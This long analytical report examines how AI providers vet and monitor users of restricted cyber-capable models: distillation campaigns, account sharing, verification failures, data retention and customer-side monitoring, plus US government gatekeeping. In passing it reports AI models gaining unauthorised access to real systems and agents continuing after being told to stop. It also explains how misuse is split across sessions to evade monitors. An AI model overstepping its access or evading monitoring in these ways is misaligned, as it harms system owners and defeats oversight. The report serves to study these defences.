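These are Anthropic's own figures. The company competes with the firms it accuses, and it used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. It traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, with support from other companies in some cases. None of the first three companies accused had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that US security agencies later made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including those three, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The agencies' notice gives Anthropic's account some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them.

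If the accusations are right, registration was the check that failed. The accounts in the February case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic caught the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

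Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded to the first three campaigns with new detection tools and stricter verification, and shared what it had learned with other developers and cloud companies. The later counts suggest that these measures didn't deter much. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba switched to another.

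Some people may have used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. The requests came through 5,380 accounts, averaging fewer than six per account per day, so no sensible limit on individual use would have caught them. Anthropic believes that one of the customers, who was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person, was probably connected to the Chinese military.

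Anthropic had not seen any attempt to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and says the campaigns targeted generally available models. This is modest evidence that restricting a model helps against bulk copying, since a copier has far fewer accounts to hide among when only a few hundred known organisations have access. Zhipu tried to extract the cyber skills of Fable, the public model in the same class, but gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

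Blocking cyber questions may not keep cyber skills out of a copied model. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when those answers contain little about the dangerous subject, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a company refused Defense Access could still get some of what it wanted by training its own model on answers to ordinary requests.

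### A fault in OpenAI's verification

In all these cases, outsiders or insiders got around a check. The check itself had been faulty in the case of Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI removed some individuals and asked them to reapply. OpenAI apologised, saying "This was our error", but it reviews the new applications under its current rules and doesn't promise to restore anyone's access.

OpenAI's notice doesn't give a date, the number of accounts or an explanation of what went wrong in the process. The fault may have let people skip part of the check, or left OpenAI without a reliable record that they had passed it. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone ineligible got in, or how long they had access. The notice doesn't mention any misuse.

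A repair like this mostly disrupts honest users. If the fault had affected 1,000 people, 2 of them malicious, removing everyone would have shut out both attackers immediately but also interrupted 998 defenders. A second review that wrongly rejected 5% of honest applicants would then have kept out about 50 of them. OpenAI still had little choice once it could no longer tell which approvals were sound. It could reduce the disruption next time by recording which checks each user passed, so that it only has to repeat the faulty one.

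### What stronger credentials would have stopped

Hardware keys and short-lived credentials protect an approved user's access from theft. They help much less when the approved user shares that access or when the provider approved the wrong person.

| How access got out | What stronger credentials would have changed |
|---|---|
| A thief used an API key for three weeks | A seven-day limit would have cut this to a week at most, unless the thief could collect the next key |
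| A thief ran up nearly $1 million in eight hours | Expiry after days would have come too late, but a list of approved network addresses might have blocked the calls |
| Malware copied a session token | A hardware key protects the login, which has already happened, so only a shorter session would have helped |
| A contractor's employee reportedly helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview | Probably little, if the employee's own access was legitimate |
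| A reseller shared its own accounts | Little, because the reseller holds the credentials |
| A company bought records of other people's conversations with Claude | Nothing, because the buyer never needed to log in |
| OpenAI's verification was faulty | Nothing, because a key shows only that the same person has come back |

Resellers can record every request and answer that passes through their servers, and Anthropic reports that they often do so without telling their customers. According to unwire.hk, SenseTime is the company that Anthropic accuses of buying conversations.

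Stronger credentials would have been the most effective protection against the thefts, but the only publicly reported leak of a restricted security model involved somebody who already had some access. One case can't show how common such leaks are, and insiders who talk to journalists are easier to discover than thieves who keep quiet.

The risk from insiders grows with the number of people who have access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at Glasswing's partners could probably use Mythos Preview and a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of this leak.

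His first point holds even if nearly everyone is trustworthy. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on access in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 3,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. For a single organisation with the 25 users that Specialized Access allows, it is about 2.5%. Seat limits therefore keep the risk low at each customer, but 200 such customers would have 5,000 users, and the chance of at least one leak would be above 99%. A provider that admits that many organisations has to plan for leaks, and the seat limits mainly make it easier to trace them.

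## What can a gatekeeper verify about use after access is granted?

After approving a user, a provider can usually see what the user sends to the model and what the model answers. But most of the facts that make a security request legitimate are found elsewhere, such as in a contract with the target's owner. The table lists six claims a provider would like to check about users of a vetted cyber tier.

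| Claim | Evidence the provider holds | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to this organisation | Business registration, email domain and an application from an administrator | Whether the organisation has changed hands since |
| This employee is at the keyboard | A login with a hardware key, or a short-lived token | Whether the employee lent the key, or malware copied the session |
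| The user may test the target | An address, if the request includes one, and the customer's promise | Who owns the machine and what the owner agreed to |
| The stated purpose is the real one | The application and the requests so far | What the user plans to do with the answer |
| The output stays inside the organisation | The customer's promise | Where anyone copied the answer afterwards |
| The end customer is acceptable | A description of the service that the approved firm sells | Who the firm's individual clients are |

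The provider gets its evidence about accounts and logins largely from public registries and cryptography. For the other claims, it relies mostly on what the customer chooses to tell it.

### An exploit for a named server

Suppose Marlow, an invented penetration testing firm, has Anthropic's Red Team Access. One of its testers gives Claude the address of a hospital's patient records server, names a known flaw in the server's software and asks for a working exploit.

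Anthropic can be fairly confident that the account is Marlow's, because the firm qualified with a credential in its own name. If the firm uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic also requires an administrator to run a command in the cloud account to prove that the firm controls it. But Anthropic made these checks when the firm applied. If somebody bought the firm last month, its registration number and credential would still be the same.

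A hardware-key login is also fairly good evidence that the right employee sent the request. But many of Marlow's requests won't come directly from a person. An overnight scan, for example, uses a service account, so Anthropic can identify the program but needs Marlow's records to find out who started it.

The contract between Marlow and the hospital would normally specify which machines Marlow may test, when, and by what methods, but Anthropic doesn't usually see it. Anthropic requires advance confirmation from in-house and government red teams. Its checklist for established testing firms doesn't include this requirement, although the programme's terms may include a similar promise. The confirmation would matter most for testing firms, because their targets nearly always belong to somebody else.

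Even a genuine contract may not cover a particular request. OpenAI counts security work as abuse if it is done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". If the hospital agreed to a test of its records server and the tester moved on to the payroll server, the second attack would break the rule. OpenAI would have to know which servers the hospital had agreed to have tested to notice the violation.

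The server's address helps a little. A public lookup may return the hospital's name, but often returns only the name of a hosting company. A private network address, such as 10.0.0.12, doesn't help, because thousands of organisations use the same one.

In principle, a provider could make a stronger check by giving the hospital a random code to publish on its server before the model helps anyone attack it. Certificate authorities can use this method to confirm that an applicant controls a website before issuing a certificate for it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such a check among its requirements, and it would have drawbacks. Some clients want to test their IT staff without warning them, and an intruder who already controlled the server could publish the code too. A dishonest tester could also leave the server's address out of the request. An exploit for a known flaw generally works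 on any server that has the flaw, so proof of permission for one server wouldn't limit where the tester used the exploit.

Marlow told Anthropic that it does penetration testing, so the request fits its stated purpose. Later requests might add some evidence. A tester normally goes on to write a report and recommend a repair. Asking how to move patient records out unnoticed might suggest theft, but a red team that imitates thieves could ask the same question.

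Marlow has to share the output with the hospital, which is paying for the findings. Marlow's report may well include the exploit, so that the hospital's engineers can confirm their repair works. Whether the exploit stays secret then depends on the hospital's security, which Anthropic never examined. If Anthropic had kept the model's answer, it could compare that answer with code from a later attack and perhaps trace the exploit to Marlow, but an attacker could make this harder by rewriting the code.

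### Why monitoring needs stored requests

A provider that can't confirm these claims can still look for signs that they are false. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, people review some of the flags, and further automated checks look for patterns across sessions and accounts. The pattern checks matter because attackers can split an attack into separate requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

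Weak evidence can add up. Suppose, for example, that 1 in 1,000 approved users is an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as a defender to send each of five kinds of request, such as asking which software version a server runs or how to compress a large database.

- After one such request, the odds that the user is an attacker rise from 1 in 999 to 3 in 999, which is a chance of about 0.3%.
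- After all five, the odds have grown by 3^5, or 243 times, to 243 in 999. That is a chance of about 20%.

A 0.3% chance is too low to justify suspending someone, but 20% justifies a closer look. At 20%, four out of five flagged users would still be innocent, so somebody needs to read the requests before acting. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* accepts that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The 20% figure is probably too high, because it treats the five requests as independent evidence, and a defender with a good reason to ask one of these questions often has a reason to ask the rest.

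The provider can only do this calculation if it still has the earlier requests. Under zero data retention (ZDR) in its original form, the provider has discarded the first four by the time the fifth arrives. If it keeps data for 30 days, it can catch an attacker who sends all five in a week. An attacker who sends one every ten days would have only about three on record at a time, and the chance would fall to 2.6%.

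The length of the record therefore matters, but the providers haven't explained how they chose it. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law or safety requires it. Anthropic introduced a retention policy for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. The policy affected only organisations that previously had zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept consumers' prompts and answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

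Stored data also helps the provider detect stolen credentials. A thief who uses Marlow's key to ask for an exploit sends the same kind of request as Marlow's testers, so the provider has a better chance of noticing the theft if it can compare requests with the firm's usual working hours, clients and volume.

Monitoring can also catch a model that does more than an honest user intended. Marlow's tester might ask an AI agent to test one server and find that it has broken into another. Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop.

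The provider can also examine the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes the plan out. A human attacker has no reason to write a plan where the provider can read it, so monitoring is likely to reveal more about a misbehaving agent than about a careful criminal.

### What monitoring has caught

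Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check that judged each request separately could easily have missed the connection between one agent collecting passwords and another using them in a later session.

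This is good evidence that Anthropic can sometimes piece together an attack spread over many sessions, but it doesn't show how often, because a misuse report contains only what the provider found. Anthropic also chose this case to explain why customers need its new monitoring system. The 50 organisations were targeted, but not necessarily broken into.

Detection may also come late, as when criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Because almost every case in the report involved less restricted models, there is very little evidence about misuse by approved members of a cyber tier. There may have been none, or approved users may be better at making misuse look like legitimate work.

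### Why customers objected

The records that help a provider find attackers also show what honest customers are doing. In Marlow's case, they would describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' servers and how to exploit them. Anyone who broke into the provider's logs would have a list of vulnerable hospitals and banks. Marlow may also have promised its clients not to share such details with another company.

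Businesses in regulated industries had a related problem, because many operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If Anthropic stored this material, they would have to add Anthropic to their list of trusted data suppliers, notify their customers and change contracts. Help Net Security concluded that these companies objected to outsiders reviewing their data, but not to review by their own staff, who already had the necessary training and clearance.

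CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* went further and reported that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This seems too broad. The GDPR covers personal data rather than trade secrets, and it allows companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis and keep it no longer than necessary. A hospital would still have good reason under the GDPR to ask why an AI company needs to keep its patients' data for a month.

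Anthropic replied that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had written that retention would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't also retain data.

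Anthropic argued in June that it couldn't detect the most sophisticated misuse without retained data. In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its frontier models. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called this a "competitive wedge". Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until that alternative was ready. By Anthropic's own argument, it accepted weaker monitoring of these customers in the meantime. Competition can evidently make it hard for one company to keep up strict monitoring alone.

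The alternatives are designed for organisations. OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention, and Anthropic also retains data on its consumer plans. A bug bounty hunter who has Defense Access through a personal plan therefore has to let Anthropic store details of unpublished flaws, while a large bank can store them in its own records.

### Leaving the data with the customer

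Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), stores the record with the customer but lets Anthropic's software search it. If Marlow used EFS with a Mythos model, the process would be roughly as follows.

1. Marlow's prompts and Claude's answers go to Marlow's own cloud storage, where Marlow encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies.
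2. Marlow keeps the data for 30 days.
3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data, looking for signs of serious misuse.
4. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It includes no prompts or answers.
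5. Marlow's security team looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert, according to Metz, but can't open the conversations. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

EFS is so far available only in beta. Anthropic announced it at the start of September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November, after private tests with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. On its help page for the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic still describes EFS as not yet generally available.

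OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) works on the same principle. Automated systems look for patterns in stored conversations, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of anything they find. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September. OpenAI now offers several arrangements, and what it can see of customers' activity varies greatly between them.

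| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's servers, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | The customer's storage | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Automated systems only, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, if a classifier flags the content | OpenAI's staff |
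| Anthropic, default for the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic's servers, for 30 days with Mythos models | Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer's cloud storage, for 30 days with Mythos models | The customer |

At OpenAI, all of these have a legal exception for images of child sexual abuse. The company keeps suspected images for manual review even under zero data retention (ZDR).

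Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. An honest company would expect this, but the notice would also let a malicious one stop its misuse before OpenAI withdraws ZDR.

Having the customer review its own alerts works well if Marlow is honest and one of its testers is misusing the model, or if a thief has stolen a key. Marlow wants to find the culprit, and it knows which tests its clients have ordered. It could check the flagged server against the hospital's contract in a few minutes, which Anthropic can't do. Marlow can therefore judge better than Anthropic's staff whether a test was permitted.

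Sending the alert to Marlow works badly if Marlow is a front for criminals, because the alert then goes to the people it is about. Anthropic would see a series of alerts from one firm and could ask questions or withdraw access, but it would have to judge Marlow's explanation without reading the conversations. An honest red team would also produce a pattern of alerts, since its job is to attack things.

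A customer that controls the storage might also delete or edit a conversation before the next scan. A provider could detect this without keeping the text by storing a hash of every conversation and checking that each conversation is still in the customer's storage and matches its hash.

Honest customers face a different problem when the provider acts on a false alarm. OpenAI can use a PSP alert to decide whether to take action against an account, and customers who want to appeal can choose to share the relevant conversations. Marlow might have to either break its promise to keep the hospital's information secret or risk losing its access. OpenAI's support page for Daybreak also warns users not to send exploit targets or confidential data about third parties unless OpenAI asks for them through an approved route. This protects the hospital, but it means the first person to review a complaint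 about a wrongly blocked request probably won't know what the target was.

In November, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, which uses protected hardware to keep prompts and answers hidden from OpenAI even while the model processes them. Any monitoring would also have to happen inside the protected hardware, and customers could use attestation to check which monitoring program was running.

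In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, argued that such methods can improve both safety and privacy. They would use technical means, not just policy, to limit what the provider can do with data. He also named open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because each new version of the monitor has a new hash. A provider wants to change its monitor quickly when attackers find a way around it, while a cautious bank wants time to examine the new version before trusting it with data.

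Anthropic describes EFS's detection as state of the art, but its announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the system catches or how many false alarms it raises. According to Help Net Security, the hundred or so companies that helped design EFS were large buyers who chose to take part. They could judge whether it met their privacy rules, but their approval is weaker evidence that it catches attackers.

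### Access through another company's cloud

If Marlow uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon receives the requests, checks the login, handles the data and sends the bill. Anthropic therefore gets less evidence about Marlow than about its direct customers.

This affects who can use the vetted tiers. By default, Anthropic requires that people can review automated flags on members of the Cyber Verification Program, and Bedrock doesn't yet support such review. Anthropic has therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. A testing firm without that exemption has to use another route, even if it meets every other requirement and runs all its software on Amazon's cloud.

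EFS offers a way round this because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's staff reading anything. The public beta includes Bedrock, where Amazon operates the safeguards and all the data stays in Amazon's environment. Google does the same for the versions of Claude that it manages. Anthropic then has to trust the cloud company to run the monitoring properly, as well as trusting the customer to investigate what the monitoring detects.

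A gatekeeper's view of use can depend on a setting. On Google's Agent Platform, members of the Cyber Verification Program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. They must also link each Google Cloud project to their application so that Anthropic can match the project to an organisation it has vetted.

Customers who want to use Daybreak through Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval by the standard route. But approval only determines who can start using the model, and OpenAI has warned that it may see less of what happens afterwards on another company's platform.

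### Working for clients

Marlow's Red Team Access doesn't cover the hospital's server. By default, Anthropic allows members of the programme to do security work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. Without further approval for external use, Marlow's test would break Anthropic's terms even if the hospital had given signed permission.

Anthropic distinguishes three ways of using Claude for clients, according to how much control the client has over the model.

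| Type | How it would work for the hospital | Can Marlow apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Marlow's staff use Claude, review the results and deliver a finished report | Yes |
| Constrained product | The hospital uses a tool that Marlow built for defensive work, such as a malware scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Yes, for Defense Access with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | The hospital can write its own prompts | Not yet |

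Anthropic makes these distinctions because it considers the danger greatest when a user can steer the model directly. In a managed service, someone from a vetted firm stands between the client and the model. In a constrained product, there is only Marlow's software between them, so Anthropic limits the product to the lowest tier and requires data retention. The exemption that lets some members use ZDR covers only internal use.

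The rule keeps raw output from the client, but a finished report can still contain dangerous material, such as a working exploit, if Marlow's staff have reviewed it. The rule prevents a client from using Marlow as an unvetted route to the model and asking for one attack tool after another.

Anthropic approves each service and product separately, and aims to decide in about a week. For a managed service, Marlow must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The checklist doesn't include a list of clients. Anthropic can judge whether the service is sensible, but Marlow decides who can buy it. A firm that takes on a new client every month will soon have many that nobody considered when Anthropic approved the service.

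OpenAI, by contrast, lets Daybreak customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, so Marlow's work for the hospital doesn't automatically require a second approval. But customers may not resell access, forward other people's requests, build Daybreak into a product or let external users reach it. OpenAI directs companies that want to do this to its separate Daybreak Partner Program. OpenAI also excludes "customer-facing workflows", which could be read to include a testing service. A firm like Marlow would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on the permission to test clients' systems.

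### Software and contracts

A server enforces some of these rules by refusing requests that break them. Others depend only on the customer's promise to comply. Approved firms could break the following rules in different ways.

| Rule | How the provider enforces it | What a dishonest firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vetted access out of the default project or workspace | Software | Send clients' requests through an approved one |
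| Set up PSP before using GPT‑6 Cyber with ZDR | Software | Make an attack resemble its usual tests |
| Only people on the named team may use Anthropic's upper tiers | Software counts the seats, but the firm chooses who fills them | Let someone else use a tester's session |
| Test only with the owner's permission | Contract | Name any server, or none |
| Managed service clients never prompt the model | Contract | Paste in a client's request and pass on the answer |
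| Users of a constrained product can't direct the model | The firm's own software, under a contract with Anthropic | Loosen the product after approval |
| No resale of Daybreak access | Contract, with help from monitoring | Forward requests through its own servers |

Software is best at verifying facts about accounts, since the provider issued the accounts and can check them on every request. Rules about permission to test and about clients concern things outside the provider's systems, so they remain in the contract. Monitoring can support the contract where a breach leaves traces. For example, a firm that resells access may suddenly send requests on unrelated subjects at all hours. A test run without permission leaves no comparable trace, because its requests look the same as those of a permitted test.

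A contract still has some force. A firm like Marlow has a reputation to protect, and its staff use Claude every day, so losing access would hurt. As with OpenAI's biology contracts, these losses would matter much less to a shell company.

The server's owner is best placed to say whether a test had permission, but the provider normally never hears from them. If the hospital noticed an attack and complained, the provider would have independent evidence to compare with Marlow's promise and could search its records for the server's address. If the hospital took six weeks to notice, a record kept for only 30 days would be gone. Under EFS, the only copy would have been in Marlow's storage from the start.

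## Who should decide who gets access?

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves who could use their restricted models, and argued in public about how widely to share them. The US government then began approving some of their customers, and critics have since questioned its choices as well as the companies'.

### Wide access, or a small group first

OpenAI's case for wide access starts from the number of people who need protection. Attackers break into clinics and local councils as well as banks, and OpenAI doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, wanted to help everyone who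 needs cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50", according to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. Objective criteria suit this aim because OpenAI never has to judge whether a hospital matters more than a bank if everybody who meets a published requirement gets access.

In June, Anthropic defended limiting access at first by saying that wider release would need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Until such safeguards exist, every new user adds some risk, so it makes sense to begin with the users who can protect the most people. For example, when Mozilla used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox, its repairs protected people who will never use the model. According to Gold, Anthropic also argued that a more gradual approach was needed to slow the arms race that AI had started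 among hackers.

Who should get access depends a lot on whose code has the flaws. If most of a hospital's weak points are in products it buys, giving its suppliers access to the model protects it fairly well. But suppliers won't check the hospital's own settings or the software it wrote itself, so if most of the weak points are there, the hospital needs access itself or has to hire a firm that has it.

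OpenAI and Anthropic were always closer than the quotations suggest. OpenAI also gave its most permissive model to a small group first. Anthropic said in June, and again in August, that it planned to offer Mythos-class capabilities through its Cyber Verification Program, and it did so with the October tiers. The lower tiers, where individuals can apply and the requirements are public, brought Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's approach. At the top, Anthropic still picks a small group, and OpenAI has moved towards Anthropic's approach by requiring separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber. The two companies now disagree mostly about how soon to widen access to each new model.

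### The case against leaving it to the companies

Baker told CNN that OpenAI did not believe "that we should be the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". One reason to agree is that developers have a commercial interest in who gets access. Amazon's cloud business was among Anthropic's first partners, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer. That doesn't prove favouritism, since Amazon's rivals Microsoft and Google were in the same group and all three maintain software that much of the world relies on. But a smaller cloud company that Anthropic left out had no way to check why. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic did not say which organisations joined in June.

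Supporters of open release think nobody should decide who gets access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose open weights for the strongest models but describe the benefits fairly. People can run open-weight models privately, audit them independently, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and depend less on a few providers. Toh and Jain also cite a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, which found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

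Events in June strengthened the case for open release. When the government acted against two of Anthropic's models, customers lost access to them within days of their launch, whereas a bank running a downloaded model would have kept it.

The main argument against publishing model weights is that safeguards on open weights don't last. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Publishing the strongest model would therefore give attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time. The argument weakens once an equally capable model is free to download, which by recent estimates takes months.

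### How the US government became a gatekeeper

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A nearly identical draft had been abruptly postponed in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models.

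The order sets up a voluntary review. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", who then get early access to help secure critical infrastructure. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

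The length of the review matters because defenders outside government lose part of their head start while they wait. If open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months, a 30-day review uses up 14% to 25% of that time. A 90-day review would have used up 43% to 75%. The government can use those days to protect its own systems, but a water company can't use the model to look for flaws until the review ends.

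About ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive that blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Anthropic took both models offline for everybody, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share.

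On 26 June, both companies announced limited releases. OpenAI restricted GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration and did not name them. It had agreed to the government's request but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline for a few more days. The order had disclaimed licensing, yet within a month officials were deciding which customers could use a new model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that there was no law, no process and no oversight.

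In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said administration officials were dictating which companies could use the latest models. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. A White House official replied that it doesn't provide approvals and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse in June, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force its main rival's newest models offline.

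CNBC's source also said that a new government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would decide which companies get access. The order gives the clearinghouse a different job. It told the Treasury to form a voluntary body that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning" for software vulnerabilities, as quoted in Aaj TV's *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). Coordinating who scans which program doesn't require the power to choose who may use a model, though officials could find it convenient to give one body both jobs.

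The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by 1 August but hadn't published it six weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking for its release. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories because they can prepare for rules that their competitors can't read.

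Some of the White House's plan for vetting AI models has leaked. It would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This would spare small developers a burden, but attackers can use those models too. The National Security Agency has a key role in the testing, as *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August. The agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so defenders abroad have reason to care that it may see new models first.

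In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Applying to become a trusted partner is harder than applying for Red Team Access, for which Anthropic at least publishes a list of the documents it wants.

### Developments since October

Anthropic vets members of its Specialized Access tier with the US government, CNA reported on 6 October. This process is more open than the unnamed list of June because applicants know that officials are involved. Anthropic hasn't explained whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. Glasswing members are exempt from a new review, but the exemption doesn't cover future models, so a foreign partner may still need approval for the next Mythos.

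Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched two services for defenders who are short of money or staff. One gives open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The other, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, gives defenders of power, water and transport systems access to frontier models and sends engineers to work with them on site. Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

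The most recent government step was a meeting on 3 December about the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern whether models behave safely and stay out of systems they shouldn't enter. They don't set rules for who gets access, although an auditor could in principle check whether a company follows its own access rules. Neither the review framework nor a list of trusted partners appears to have been public by the time of the meeting.

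### Who is left out

Defenders outside the United States have the least secure position. The nine founding partners that CyberScoop names, from Amazon Web Services to Palo Alto Networks, are all American, and eight of them are technology organisations. The June group was broader, with about 150 members from 15 countries, but the number of countries doesn't show how evenly membership was spread, since one country could have had about 136 of the members.

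In September, Anthropic's newest restricted model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports, from the company's announcement, that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. A hospital group in Kenya or Brazil uses much of the same software as one in Ohio, so it benefits when the supplier repairs that software, but it may wait longer for help with its own systems.

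The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute, a close ally's testing agency, until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1, though it had tested GPT‑6 Astra before release.

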